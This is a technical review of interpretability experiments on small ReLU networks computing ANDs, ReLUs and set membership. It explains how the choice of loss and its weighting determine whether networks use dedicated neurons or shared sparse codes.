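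After training on 200,000 examples, a network with three outputs and 24 ANDs got all outputs right on 95.05% of new inputs. The division was a little less clean, and one neuron added up all the inputs. Only three or four neurons opposed every output, which left about nine supporting neurons for each output. Networks with a single output therefore seem to use more opposing neurons than they need. First attempts with four outputs and as many ANDs as neurons had error rates of around a third.

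If this division continued as each output was given fewer ANDs, a network with one AND per output would have dedicated neurons, provided there were enough of them. But Newgas's networks, which had one output per AND, shared every neuron even when there were enough to dedicate. The two sets of experiments differ in their losses, in how often each input appears in an AND and in their use of weight decay, so it isn't clear which difference matters. The multi-output networks do at least show that a network can share neurons within one OR without sharing them between outputs.

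### Recognizing names with two neurons

A name-recognition experiment from 2026 has the same logical form, but its hidden layer has only six neurons for eight ANDs. The network receives one first name and one last name, and should output true if they belong to the same famous athlete. There are eight athletes, so the network has 16 inputs, one for each first or last name, and exactly two are true at a time. Eight of the 64 possible pairs should give a true output.

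A hand-built network solves this with shared codes. Each athlete has a number from 0 to 7, written as three binary digits. For each digit, one neuron takes as input the names of the four athletes who have a 0 there, and another takes the names of the four who have a 1. All these weights are 1 and the bias is −1, so a neuron fires only if both of the names present are among its inputs. The output is the sum of the six neurons' values minus 2.5.

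Two names from the same athlete agree on all three digits, so three neurons fire and the output is 0.5. Names from different athletes agree on at most two digits, so the output is at most −0.5. The method needs two neurons per binary digit, or 12 neurons for 64 athletes.

The trained six-neuron network only partly used this method. A couple of its neurons supported several correct combinations, as in the hand-built version. Others worked in pairs, opposing incorrect combinations by a method that doesn't detect the individual ANDs.

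In its pure form, that second method needs only two neurons for any number of athletes. Each first name gets a different score, and the matching last name gets the negative of that score. For example, Babe is 1 and Ruth is −1, while Peyton is 2 and Manning is −2. One neuron computes ReLU(total) and the other computes ReLU(−total), where total is the sum of the two names' scores. The output is 0.5 minus both activations.

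- For Peyton Manning the total is 2 − 2 = 0. Both neurons are silent and the output is 0.5, which counts as true.
- For Peyton Ruth the total is 2 − 1 = 1. The first neuron outputs 1, the second outputs 0, and the final output is −0.5, which counts as false.

Both are opposing neurons, with opposite weights on matching inputs, much like those in the networks of Adler and colleagues. They are enough here because exactly one first name and one last name are present. If Babe, Ruth and Peyton were all present, the total would be 2 and the network would answer false, even though Babe and Ruth match. Adler and colleagues trained on examples with up to six true inputs, so cancellation alone wouldn't have been enough.

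Gradient descent can find the two-neuron solution. The neurons in the experiments used a leaky ReLU, which outputs a small fraction of a negative total instead of 0. Training reached the solution reliably when the scores started negative. From other starting points, it needed extra help, such as noise from small batches or a learning rate that fell steeply during training, to escape local minima.

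They also tested the solution's stability by adding random noise to every trained weight, in proportion to the weight's size. Noise of about 10% was enough to reduce accuracy, but further training restored the perfect solution. Recovery became harder as the noise increased beyond that.

The method is somewhat sensitive to noise because it depends on exact cancellation. Suppose the eight scores are evenly spaced from −3.5 to 3.5. With 10% noise, the total for a matching pair at either end of the range has a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is as large as the distance to the cut-off. With more athletes, the scores must be closer together relative to the largest one. The network uses fewer neurons by relying on precise weights to tell the names apart.

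This shortcut can't work for a task that requires every AND separately. Every correct combination, such as Babe Ruth or Peyton Manning, leaves both hidden neurons at exactly 0, so no readout could distinguish one from another.

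## How the loss decides between dedicated neurons and shared codes

The clearest evidence about what makes training share neurons comes from two tasks that involve no ANDs. In one, a small network outputs the ReLU of each of its inputs. In the other, it identifies which of its inputs are active. Both tasks have more outputs than neurons, so, as in the all-pairs task, the network can either compute some outputs exactly or approximate all of them by sharing neurons. In the ReLU task, training has produced both kinds of solution, and changing one number in the loss was enough to switch between them. The shared codes it found look much like those of the sparse construction.

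### A hundred ReLUs from fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the ReLU task in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* as a test case for methods that split a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network has m = 100 inputs and d = 50 hidden neurons without biases. Most inputs are 0, and each active (nonzero) input has a random value between −1 and 1. For every input x, the network should output ReLU(x).

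A dedicated neuron computes one of these functions exactly, so the naive baseline is exact for 50 inputs and always outputs 0 for the other 50. The average of ReLU(x)² over values between −1 and 1 is 1/6, so the baseline's squared error averages 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input.

On sparse inputs, the trained network did better than that. It also responded to all 100 inputs about equally, with several neurons contributing to each output. Braun and colleagues concluded that the network was computing more ReLUs than it had neurons.

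When only one input is active, no network of this kind can beat the naive baseline at computing ReLUs under squared error. Suppose the active input is positive. Doubling it doubles every neuron's output, so a 100 × 100 table describes the network's whole response, with each column listing the 100 outputs when one input equals 1. The correct table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else, but the network's table has rank at most 50 because the signal passes through 50 neurons. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the squared differences between the two tables add up to at least 50, which equals the baseline's total error from dropping 50 inputs.

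### An accidental linear term

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to an unintended term in the target. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of both this paper and the one it corrects.

The original network encoded its 100 inputs in a 1,000-dimensional vector, with a random direction for each input. The neurons took this vector as input and added their output to it, and a final map projected the sum onto the same 100 directions. Because the sum still contained the inputs, the target was x + ReLU(x).

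Random directions are only approximately perpendicular, so reading an input back also picks up a little of every other active input. If the columns of W are the directions, the final map returns WᵀWx where it should return x. The difference is Mx, with M = I − WᵀW. The neurons have to make up this difference, so what they are really trained to output is

y = ReLU(x) + Mx.

Training therefore rewarded the network for producing a fixed linear mixture of the inputs as well as for the ReLUs.

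Bhagat and colleagues then trained a plain network with 50 neurons directly on this target and chose M themselves. An M like the original reproduced the earlier results. A random M gave a similar advantage, and a symmetric random M matched the earlier results almost exactly. With M = 0, the network no longer beat the naive baseline on sparse inputs.

The advantage also depended on the amount of mixing. The entries of M came from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. As σ increased from 0 to 0.08, the loss fell until σ was about 0.03 and then rose.

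When a network trained with mixing was trained further on targets without mixing, its loss went straight back to the naive level. This suggests that mixing does more than help training find a good shared circuit that would then work without it.

The weights suggest how the network exploited the mixture. An eigenvector of M is a combination of inputs that M multiplies by a single number, its eigenvalue. About 50 of M's eigenvectors have positive eigenvalues, and the 50 neurons read from and wrote to directions mostly in the space spanned by these eigenvectors. The product of the two weight matrices preserved these directions and strongly weakened the others, with a sharp drop around the fiftieth.

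The table argument would predict this. With mixing, the correct table for positive inputs is I + M. M makes some combinations of inputs larger in the target and others smaller, and a network limited to 50 dimensions does best by reproducing the 50 largest. It then leaves out less than the naive baseline does on clean targets. We can estimate the gain for a symmetric random M by assuming that the network does this perfectly for positive inputs and outputs 0 for negative ones. Its loss is then lowest at σ ≈ 0.028, at about 0.063 instead of 0.083. With more mixing, the error on negative inputs grows faster than the gain.

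The estimate is idealized, but its turning point is close to the one found in the sweep. It also suggests that the original network's dimensions were an unlucky choice, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032, which is nearly the most favorable amount of mixing.

The account is incomplete. Bhagat and colleagues built weights by hand from a factorization of M. These weights also beat the naive baseline over a range of σ, but they didn't match the trained network's loss and were less sparse. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs without error bars. Still, I + M explains the loss advantage well, and the test with continued training is hard to explain any other way.

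On dense inputs, trained networks slightly beat the naive baseline by using a different shortcut. They gave 50 inputs one neuron each and used small positive readout weights to add a roughly constant value to the other 50 outputs, whose correct average is above 0. A hand-built network of this type did at least as well as the trained ones.

### Changing the exponent

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared losses on the clean task, without the mixing. They kept 100 inputs and 50 neurons and made each input active with probability 2%. For the loss, they raised each error to some power and averaged the results.

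When the loss raised each error to the usual power of 2, the network learned half of the functions almost perfectly and ignored the rest. With each higher power tested (2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8), it learned all 100 about equally well. To measure how unequal the outputs were, the standard deviation of the 100 squared errors was divided by their mean. A network that computes exactly half of its outputs perfectly and has equal errors on the others scores 1. Networks trained on squared error scored 0.999, and those trained with higher powers scored between 0.028 and 0.046. These scores varied by at most 0.003 across ten random starting points.

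The table of responses suggests why a power of 2.5 behaves so differently from a power of 2, if we again consider a single positive input and therefore only the linear part of the problem. One option is to drop half of the inputs. The other is to project all 100 onto a 50-dimensional space that treats them alike. With the projection, each input reaches its own output at half strength, so the error there is 1/2. It also leaks into the other 99 outputs, causing an error of about 0.05 in each, and the squares of those errors add up to 1/4.

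| Power | Error if half are dropped | Error if all are shared | Advantage of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.47 | 0.3 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 2.1 times |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.6 times |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 7.9 times |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 32 times |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 128 times |

(The errors are summed over all outputs and averaged over which input is active, for an input of 1. The shared column assumes that the leakage is spread evenly.)

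Squared error gives the same penalty whether one output is off by 1 half of the time or every output is off by a little. Any power above two favors many small errors over a few large ones, and any power below two favors a few large errors.

The ReLU probably breaks the tie at power 2 in favor of dedicated neurons. If a neuron serves two inputs, one positive and one negative, the negative input cancels part of the positive one's signal before the ReLU, which adds to the error. A dedicated neuron doesn't have this problem. At higher powers, the advantage of sharing outweighs this added error when inputs are sparse.

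The network could also share neurons without using codes made of several neurons, by pairing up the inputs and giving each pair one neuron. The squared error would again be 0.5, but the fourth-power error would be higher than with codes that each overlap a little with many others. Each input would leak into only one other output, at half strength, so the fourth-power error would be 1/16 + 1/16 = 0.125, twice as much as when the leakage is spread over 99 outputs.

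### Why the outputs are too small

In the networks trained on fourth powers, a single positive input x produced an output of about 0.81x. The same linear picture explains this number surprisingly well.

Outputs at half strength are best for squared error but not for fourth powers. Let g be the fraction of an input that reaches its own output. If the network scales up its readout to increase g, the leakage grows too, and its squares add up to g². Spread evenly over 99 outputs, this leakage adds only g⁴/99 to the fourth-power error, so the total is

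(1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99,

which is lowest at g ≈ 0.82. If the leakage varies from output to output like a normal distribution, its contribution is three times as large and the best value is 0.76. The measured value of 0.81 lies between the two.

The best total is between 0.006 and 0.013, which is 37 to 89 times better than dropping half the inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured a factor of about 28. The real advantage should be smaller because their networks often had two or more active inputs, which caused collisions.

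The formula also predicts the squared error, which at g = 0.82 is 0.18² + 0.82² ≈ 0.70, or 1.4 times the naive baseline's 0.5. Borobia and colleagues, a separate group, trained networks on the same task with both losses. They found a mean squared error of 0.00119 for the fourth-power networks and 0.00083 for the others, a ratio of 1.43. Their inputs were active 1% of the time, so 0.00083 corresponds almost exactly to the naive baseline's 0.083 per active input.

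The shared networks have higher squared error than the dedicated ones, so gradient descent didn't fail to find a better shared solution when it minimized that loss. Which solution is better depends on whether one would rather have 50 exact functions or 100 that are all about 20% too small and slightly noisy.

A purely linear network is the shortcut to rule out here, much as the additive readout is for ANDs. It could output half of every input, which would make its error half the input's size whether the input is positive or negative. Under a fourth-power loss, this beats the naive baseline by a factor of about four. The trained network beats the baseline by a factor of 28, so its ReLUs were helping to reduce the loss.

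### The codes that training found

The input weights of the fourth-power network fall into two groups. Most are slightly negative, averaging −0.02, and the rest are clearly positive, averaging 0.34. An input's code is the set of neurons to which it has a large positive weight. Codes contain 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes. Two codes therefore share about 0.55 neurons on average.

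Each neuron here reads about 11 of the 100 inputs, close to the density of 0.1 in the worked example of the sparse construction. As in that construction, the codes look random, and the readout of an input mostly uses the neurons in its code. These similarities are the best evidence that gradient descent can find sparse codes like the hand-built ones.

Only the codes are similar, though. In the sparse construction, a bias of −1 keeps a neuron inactive until two of its inputs are true. The ReLU network has no biases, and its neurons fire for a single positive input. It has to keep inputs apart, while a network computing ANDs has to detect when two of them occur together. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the match suggestive but not exact.

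To test whether the set of active neurons identifies the input, they took the activity values that one input produced on its code, moved them onto another input's code, and applied the readout. If the set does identify the input, the largest output should now belong to the second input. This happened for every pair of inputs with codes of equal length.

The test shows that the readout recognizes inputs by which neurons are active, not by how strongly each one fires. It doesn't show that neurons are shared, because a network with dedicated neurons would also pass. Moving a value from one input's neuron to another's would change that network's output in the same way. The evidence for sharing is that the network gets low errors on all 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, and that each neuron belongs to about 11 codes.

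To find out how much of the network this description captures, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rebuilt it from the codes and three numbers. One number replaced all the large input weights and another all the small ones. For the readout, they took the pseudoinverse of the resulting weight matrix, the standard way to undo a linear map as far as possible, and multiplied it by the third number. They also tried the same recipe with codes they designed themselves. The table gives the fourth-power loss of several networks relative to the trained one.

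| Network | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 |
| Trained input weights, pseudoinverse readout | 1.15 |
| Trained codes and three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codes, balanced and with small overlaps | 1.12 |
| Random codes with small overlaps | 1.36 |
| Balanced codes, overlaps left to chance | 1.67 |
| Random codes, overlaps left to chance | 1.90 |
| Half the inputs served, constant added to the rest | about 26 |
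| Naive baseline | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

(All the designed and random codes have five neurons each. Balanced means that every neuron belongs to the same number of codes.)

A solution described by three numbers and a list of codes has a loss within 13% of the trained network's, while every solution without shared codes has a loss more than 20 times higher. Which neurons make up a code hardly matters. It matters more that no two codes overlap much, as one would expect when the largest errors dominate the loss.

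The remaining 13% is only partly understood. Letting each input weight take its own value, with the codes unchanged, reduces the excess to 5%. Neurons that belong to more codes tend to have smaller weights, perhaps because they are more heavily loaded. The number of codes a neuron belongs to explains about two thirds of the variation in weights. But when every neuron belongs to the same number of codes, the best weights still vary almost as much, and it is unclear why. The trained readout also differs slightly from a pseudoinverse. A network trained from the start with a pseudoinverse readout comes within 5% of the unrestricted one, so most of the 15% in the table arises because the trained input weights had adapted to a different readout.

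The result doesn't depend on feeding the inputs directly to the neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim restored the random directions in 1,000 dimensions without the path that had caused the mixing and got the same codes and almost identical numbers. When they compressed the 100 inputs into 50 dimensions before the neurons, the errors became less even, with a score of 0.20. With 1,000 inputs, 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, the score was 0.06. They didn't examine the codes in the last two cases, so the even errors only suggest that the networks shared neurons in the same way.

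### A second group's networks

Borobia and colleagues tested their trained networks on true/false inputs, which brings the comparison closer to ANDs. They counted an output above a cut-off as true and measured how often the network identified the whole set of true inputs. With one true input, networks trained on squared error succeeded 49% of the time, about as expected if they handled half of the inputs. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error succeeded every time with three true inputs and 84% of the time with four.

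A linear readout from before the ReLU, again with a cut-off, did even better with four true inputs, at 98.5%. Success on this test therefore shows that the inputs remain distinguishable, but not that the neurons compute anything new. A cut-off is unsuitable for judging ANDs for the same reason.

In a larger set of runs, they calculated how many inputs could be true at once, in the worst case, before at least one input could no longer be identified by any linear rule. With 100 neurons and 200 inputs, the limit was about six for fourth-power training, one for squared error, and about four for an untrained random layer. By this measure, squared error made the hidden layer worse than random because it left many inputs unrepresented, while the fourth-power loss modestly improved on random weights.

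They also trained a readout on a frozen random hidden layer. The limit stayed at about four, so the improvement to six came from training the hidden weights. The frozen-layer control on the all-pairs task also showed that training the hidden weights helped.

### A network that behaves like a Bloom filter

Training can also find sparse codes under a loss that isn't a power of the error. In a 2026 experiment, a small ReLU network received a few active tokens (words or pieces of words) from a large vocabulary and had to assign them equal probabilities and all other tokens zero. Each active token came with a random positive strength, which the network had to ignore. The vector carrying this information had far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens.

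The trained network behaved much like a Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a set that Burton Bloom proposed in 1970. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Each possible element has a few fixed positions in the row, effectively chosen at random, and adding the element sets those positions to 1. If any of an element's positions is still 0, the element is not in the set. If all of them are 1, it probably is, although other elements may together have set those bits. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) notes that the filter guarantees no false negatives but allows occasional false positives.

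Each token's code in the network serves as its fixed positions. The experimenter also built a version by hand, which shows how ReLUs can do the rest of the computation. Suppose token A has the code {2, 5, 9} and strength 0.6, and token B has the code {5, 7, 11} and strength 1.4.

1. The network adds each token's strength to its positions. Positions 2 and 9 now hold 0.6, positions 7 and 11 hold 1.4, and position 5 holds 2.
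2. For each position with value x, a neuron computes ReLU(x − 0.5) and the network subtracts the result from x. This leaves 0.5 wherever x was at least 0.5, and 0 wherever it was 0. All five positions now hold 0.5, so the strengths have disappeared and only the union of the two codes is left.
3. Each token's score is the sum over its own code. A and B both get 1.5. A token with the code {2, 7, 12} gets 1, because position 12 is empty.
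4. The network multiplies the scores by a large number, say 20, and converts them into probabilities with a softmax, which makes a token e times as likely for each extra point. The 10 points between A and the third token make A about 22,000 times as likely.

A token with the code {5, 9, 11} would also score 1.5, even though it isn't active. A, B and this false positive would each get a probability of 1/3.

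The trained network had the expected features. Its input weights formed two clusters, which gave each token a seemingly random code. The weights from the neurons back to the vector were strongly negative exactly where the input weights were strongly positive, as in the subtraction step. The positions in the union held a wide range of values before the neurons acted and nearly equal values afterwards.

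The network also made the same kind of mistakes as a Bloom filter. On most inputs, it assigned nearly all the probability to the active tokens. Occasionally an inactive token received about as much probability as each active one, and in the case examined in detail, that token's code lay entirely inside the union of the active codes. Tokens whose codes had just one position outside that union received smaller, similar probabilities. The network also worked on inputs with more active tokens than those in training.

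The loss helps explain why the network didn't ignore part of the vocabulary. Training minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows without limit as the probability assigned to a correct token approaches 0. Suppose four of 1,000 tokens are active and the network can recognize only half of the vocabulary. If two of the four are unrecognized, it does best by spreading half of the probability over the 500 tokens it can't recognize. The two active ones then get 0.001 each instead of 0.25, for a loss of 0.5 × ln(250) ≈ 2.8. A false positive in a shared code only reduces each active token's share from 1/4 to 1/5, for a loss of ln(5/4) ≈ 0.22, and it happens rarely. With this divergence, as with high powers of the error, failing completely on some outputs raises the loss far more than making small errors on many.

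Tolerating rare failures also reduces the number of positions the scheme needs. By the standard formula for Bloom filters, about 96 positions would be enough for this example with a false positive rate of 1%. Reducing the rate to 0.1% takes only about 19 more positions.

Overlap between codes can therefore help. If the codes of the active tokens share positions, their union is smaller, and fewer inactive codes fit inside it. In the ReLU network, overlap between the codes of active inputs only causes errors.

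The description of the trained network is incomplete. The large weights vary in size, and a calculation from the codes alone underestimates how evenly the network divides the probability. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that much the same things remain unexplained in both networks: the unequal weights within codes, the exact form of the readout, and why the trained networks outperform the designed ones.

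### Why the all-pairs network shared neurons anyway

Newgas trained the all-pairs networks on root-mean-square error, which ranks networks in the same order as squared error. Those networks learned the dense two-valued circuit, even though squared error leads to dedicated neurons in the ReLU task. The most important difference between the set-ups is probably how they weight the outputs.

Without Newgas's reweighting, shared codes would not have beaten dedicated neurons in the all-pairs task either. With m = 100, d = 1,000 and s = 3, the same rank argument applies to a table with a row for each of the 161,700 inputs and a column for each of the 4,950 ANDs. The 1,000 neurons and a constant can produce a table of rank at most 1,001. The best such table has a squared error of 2.34 per input, summed over all outputs. The naive baseline's error is 2.39, so no circuit of this size can improve on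 it by more than about 2%. A network with 901 dedicated neurons and 99 neurons that copy inputs achieves the minimum error exactly.

Newgas's weighting gives the true pairs a third of the total weight. The naive baseline misses about 80% of them, so its average squared error is 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27, compared with about 0.007 for the dense two-valued circuit. The reweighting penalizes missed ANDs heavily and widespread interference lightly, as a higher power does in the ReLU task.

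The same change should favor sharing in the ReLU task without changing the exponent. Suppose the loss is the squared error on the active output plus the average squared error on the 99 others. For a single positive input, dropping half the inputs still gives a loss of 0.5. Sharing gives a loss of (1 − g)² + g²/99, which is about 0.01 at the best value of g. Before accounting for collisions, sharing therefore reduces the loss by a factor of about 50.

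The tasks also differ in the number of outputs per neuron, with two in the ReLU task and about five in the all-pairs task. This seems a less likely explanation. Borobia and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with four inputs per neuron, and those trained on squared error still couldn't reliably distinguish all their inputs when two were true. The all-pairs networks still shared neurons when they had 5,000 or 10,000 of them, more than one per output.

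Newgas also used weight decay, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't mention using. Weight decay may explain the sharing in the wide all-pairs networks, but at 1,000 neurons it favors dedicated neurons. The squared weights of 1,000 dedicated neurons add up to about 4,000, compared with 6,400 for the dense circuit. Weight decay wouldn't favor sharing in the ReLU task either, because the squared weights of 50 dedicated neurons add up to 100, and no shared solution with an equally low squared error on single inputs can have a smaller total.

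The starting point may also contribute, because a random hidden layer is already close to a good shared solution on the all-pairs task. In the ReLU task, the random network's fourth-power loss was twice the naive baseline's, but training still reached shared codes from random weights, so a good starting point doesn't seem necessary.

None of these experiments changes only the weighting. Training the all-pairs network with ordinary squared error, and the ReLU network with squared error and extra weight on the active outputs, would be particularly informative. If the weighting is what matters, the all-pairs network should lose its dense circuit and the ReLU network should start to share neurons. The all-pairs network could also be trained on fourth powers without reweighting. By the estimates used above for the dense circuit, a scaled-down version of that circuit would then have about a seventh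 of the naive baseline's loss, so the network would probably still share neurons, though not necessarily in the same circuit.

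## How accuracy changes with sparsity, width and the number of ANDs

The weighting of the loss largely determines whether sharing neurons lowers it. When it does, different factors limit accuracy in the two AND tasks. In the all-pairs task, the dense two-valued circuit gets noisier as more inputs are true and less noisy as the layer widens, while the number of ANDs should have little effect. In networks trained on an OR of ANDs, errors appear when the number of ANDs reaches about the width of the layer.

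### Width and sparsity in the all-pairs task

Newgas found the dense circuit at almost every width from 20 neurons to 10,000, and the loss fell as the layer widened. Plots of individual neurons at s = 3 show two tight clusters of weights across this range. Newgas concludes that networks also use the circuit at other reasonable levels of sparsity, based on similarity scores of whole weight matrices, which are weaker evidence.

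The two-valued pattern is weak evidence of accuracy. With 1,000 neurons, s = 3 and one readout weight per neuron class, the circuit's squared error, averaged over the three kinds of pair, is about 0.005. This error is inversely proportional to d, so with 20 neurons it would be about 0.25, which is worse than the 0.22 from a network that outputs 1/3 for every pair. Scaling down the 20-neuron readout and adding a constant reduces its error to about 0.12, so the readout contains some information about the ANDs but is far from solving the task.

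Newgas estimates that the variance of each output grows as s²/d, where s is the number of true inputs and d is the number of neurons. If s doubles from 3 to 6, a layer of 1,000 neurons has to grow to 4,000 to stay equally accurate. With ten true inputs it would need about 11,000, more than twice the 4,950 neurons that would compute every pair exactly with one neuron each.

We can check the rule on an untrained layer with weights of +1 and −1, where the error can be calculated exactly. The average squared error is 10.7/d for three true inputs, 53/d for six and 173/d for ten. Doubling s from 3 to 6 takes about five times as many neurons to keep the same error, slightly more than the rule predicts. For large s the error approaches 2.1s²/d, so the rule describes the trend well but somewhat underestimates how fast the error grows with s at the sizes in the experiments.

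s²/d doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so 1,000 neurons should on average be about as accurate on the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 inputs as on the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, as long as only three inputs are true. The worst errors would be larger, because there are more chances of an unlucky combination. If this is right, the ratio of about five pairs per neuron in Newgas's main experiments isn't a limit on what training can achieve. All the reported results are for m = 100, so this prediction is untested.

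### When adding up the inputs works nearly as well

From about s = 10, the networks tended to learn other solutions, particularly when d was no larger than m. In some, the first layer stayed near its random initial weights and training mainly changed the readout. Others learned a purely additive circuit with outputs of roughly 0.4(vᵢ + vⱼ).

The factor of 0.4 is what least squares gives without a constant term. Suppose the output is a(vᵢ + vⱼ) and the three kinds of pair count equally. A pair with no true inputs gets 0, which is correct. A pair with one gets a where it should get 0, and a pair with two gets 2a where it should get 1. The sum of the squared errors is

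a² + (1 − 2a)²,

which is lowest when 10a = 4, or a = 0.4. The three outputs are then 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and the average squared error is (0 + 0.16 + 0.04)/3 ≈ 0.067. A network that always outputs 0 scores 0.333, so adding up the inputs removes 80% of the error without computing a single AND.

This circuit gives higher outputs to pairs with both inputs true than to all other pairs, so a cut-off at 0.6 would classify every pair correctly. But its output for pairs with exactly one true input is far too high, at 0.4 instead of 0. With ten true inputs out of 100, 45 pairs have both inputs true and 900 have exactly one. If a later neuron added up all the outputs to count the true ANDs, it would get 0.8 × 45 + 0.4 × 900 = 396 instead of 45.

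The trained slope of 0.4 is slightly odd, because Newgas's readout includes a constant, and the best additive readout with a constant has a slope of 0.5, a constant of −1/6 and an error of 0.056. Weight decay may explain the difference, since it pulls the slope down. Newgas gives the formula only as a rough description, so the networks may also have had a small negative constant.

Why does the dense circuit give way at around ten true inputs? A readout doesn't have to choose between adding and computing ANDs. It can mix the two. Let v be the average squared error of a readout that computes the ANDs correctly on average but with noise. Giving it a share g of the output, and the best additive readout the rest, results in an error of

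(1 − g)²/18 + g²v.

At the best g, this error is lower than the additive error of 1/18 by the fraction (1/18)/(1/18 + v). In the next table, v is the error of the +1 and −1 layer, and the additive part is assumed to have no noise of its own.

| True inputs | Neurons | Additive readout alone | Best mixture | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.056 | 0.037 | 34% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.009 | 84% |
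| 10 | 100 | 0.056 | 0.054 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 24% |

Trained weights would do somewhat better than these, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. With 100 neurons and ten true inputs, computing the ANDs improves accuracy by only a few percent.

Even that small gain is hard to get when d is at most m. Copying 100 inputs through 100 neurons without noise takes essentially the whole layer, and each neuron has to stay on the linear part of its ReLU. A neuron has to leave the linear part to help compute ANDs, which distorts the copy. A layer of 1,000 neurons has enough neurons to do both. This would explain why Newgas saw the fallback mostly in narrow layers, but no experiment has tested this.

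In the most extreme case Newgas shows, 50 of the 100 inputs are true and the network has 100 neurons. The inputs are no longer sparse, since 1,225 pairs have both members true, 2,500 have one true and 1,225 have none. By the same estimate, computing ANDs would improve on the additive readout by about 0.1%.

This network's weights were spread more evenly, and its lack of class C neurons fits an additive circuit. A neuron's readout weight has to follow roughly the product of its weights on the two inputs to read out an AND, and the sum of those weights to read out a sum. When both input weights are negative, their product is positive but their sum is negative.

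### Lengthening the list of ANDs

Adler and colleagues varied the number of ANDs. Their networks had 32 inputs, a hidden layer of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and one output, which had to be true if any AND on a hidden list was true. The lists contained between 2 and 64 four-input ANDs drawn at random, so the longer lists used the same input in several ANDs.

For each combination of width and list length, they trained ten networks on different random lists. Each network trained on 20,000 examples for up to 100 passes, stopping early if progress stalled. Every example had between four and six true inputs. Half of the examples satisfied an AND on the list, and the other half had exactly three of the four inputs of some AND set to true.

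At all three widths, training error began to rise when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. Since the errors were on the training examples, a shortage of data can't explain them.

With 64 neurons and four ANDs, each AND had about 14 code neurons (supporting neurons with positive weights on all four of its inputs). As the number of ANDs grew, the average number of code neurons per AND fell, and errors began when it dropped below a value somewhere between 1.5 and 2. The number of ANDs with no code neurons rose along with the error, though the networks could tolerate a few of them. Overlap between different ANDs' code neurons didn't seem to cause the errors.

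With short lists of ANDs, almost every supporting neuron had a negative bias. At all three widths, negative biases became less common once lists reached about 15 to 20 ANDs. Errors began before this point with 16 neurons but after it with 32 or 64, so a negative bias seems helpful but not essential. Adler and colleagues suggest that negative weights on some inputs can partly replace it.

### How many codes fit into a layer

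Adler and colleagues explain the limit by counting positive weights. With d neurons, m inputs and k ANDs, the estimate goes as follows.

1. About half of the neurons support a true answer, which leaves d/2.
2. About half of each neuron's weights are positive. If all of them were positive, the neuron couldn't distinguish four true inputs from one AND from four true inputs from different ANDs. The supporting neurons therefore have (d/2) × (m/2) = dm/4 positive weights in total.
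3. Each time a neuron joins an AND's code, it uses four of them, so there is room for dm/16 memberships.
4. Divided among k ANDs, this gives an average code of dm/(16k) neurons.

With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 ANDs, the estimate is 32 × 32/(16 × 32) = 2 code neurons per AND, and the trained networks had almost exactly that many. With 64 ANDs, the estimate is 1, and the networks had slightly more.

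The estimate also explains why the three widths behaved alike. With 32 inputs, it simplifies to 2d/k code neurons per AND, which equals 2 when there are as many ANDs as neurons. The limit of one AND per neuron may therefore result from using 32 inputs. If two code neurons per AND are enough in general, the limit is k = dm/32, so 128 inputs would allow about four ANDs per neuron. The networks trained to detect four consecutive true values are consistent with this. They had 128 inputs, 128 neurons and 125 ANDs, and they worked well. The estimate for them is about eight code neurons per AND, but they had almost 13 because neighbouring ANDs share inputs and can use the same positive weights.

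Such sharing also means that the estimate is not a ceiling. If half the weights were positive at random, one supporting neuron in 16 would belong to any given AND's code by chance, giving d/32 code neurons per AND however many ANDs there are. With 32 inputs and 64 ANDs, the packing estimate is also d/32, so matching it there is weak evidence of careful packing. In a further set of runs with 64 ANDs and layers of up to 128 neurons, codes were 1.7 to 2 times as common as chance, and so well above the estimate. The match at 32 ANDs is more convincing because chance would give only one code neuron per AND, not two.

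A count of positive weights also doesn't measure how well the network uses them. In the experiment of Kong and colleagues, eight neurons had to detect eight ANDs with 32 separate inputs between them, for which the estimate is again exactly 2. Splitting the neurons without adding any nonzero weights still improved performance, especially when the split kept each AND's inputs together, so the arrangement of the weights must have made the difference.

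Adler and colleagues say that the networks seem to have no "Plan B" once the codes no longer fit. Two partial substitutes appeared, but neither prevented the errors. In supporting neurons, patterns with three positive weights and one negative became slightly more common than chance, and the opposing neurons switched to patterns with two of each.

Unlike the OR networks, the all-pairs networks could fall back on adding up the inputs, which removes most of the error in their task. This difference probably comes from the examples. In the OR task, true and false examples both contain four to six true inputs, so the sum of the inputs barely helps predict the answer. It would probably have been more useful if the false examples had contained fewer true inputs.

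### ANDs of two inputs

Errors began at about one AND per neuron, so Adler and colleagues say they didn't really achieve superposition in these experiments. They add that networks trained on two-input ANDs can handle many more of them, but they only remark on this within the packing argument and give no error rates, list lengths or widths.

The remark is plausible. A supporting neuron with random signs has a one in four chance of positive weights on both inputs of a pair. With 32 neurons, each two-input AND would have about four code neurons by chance, compared with one for a four-input AND, so a shortage of positive weights shouldn't be the problem.

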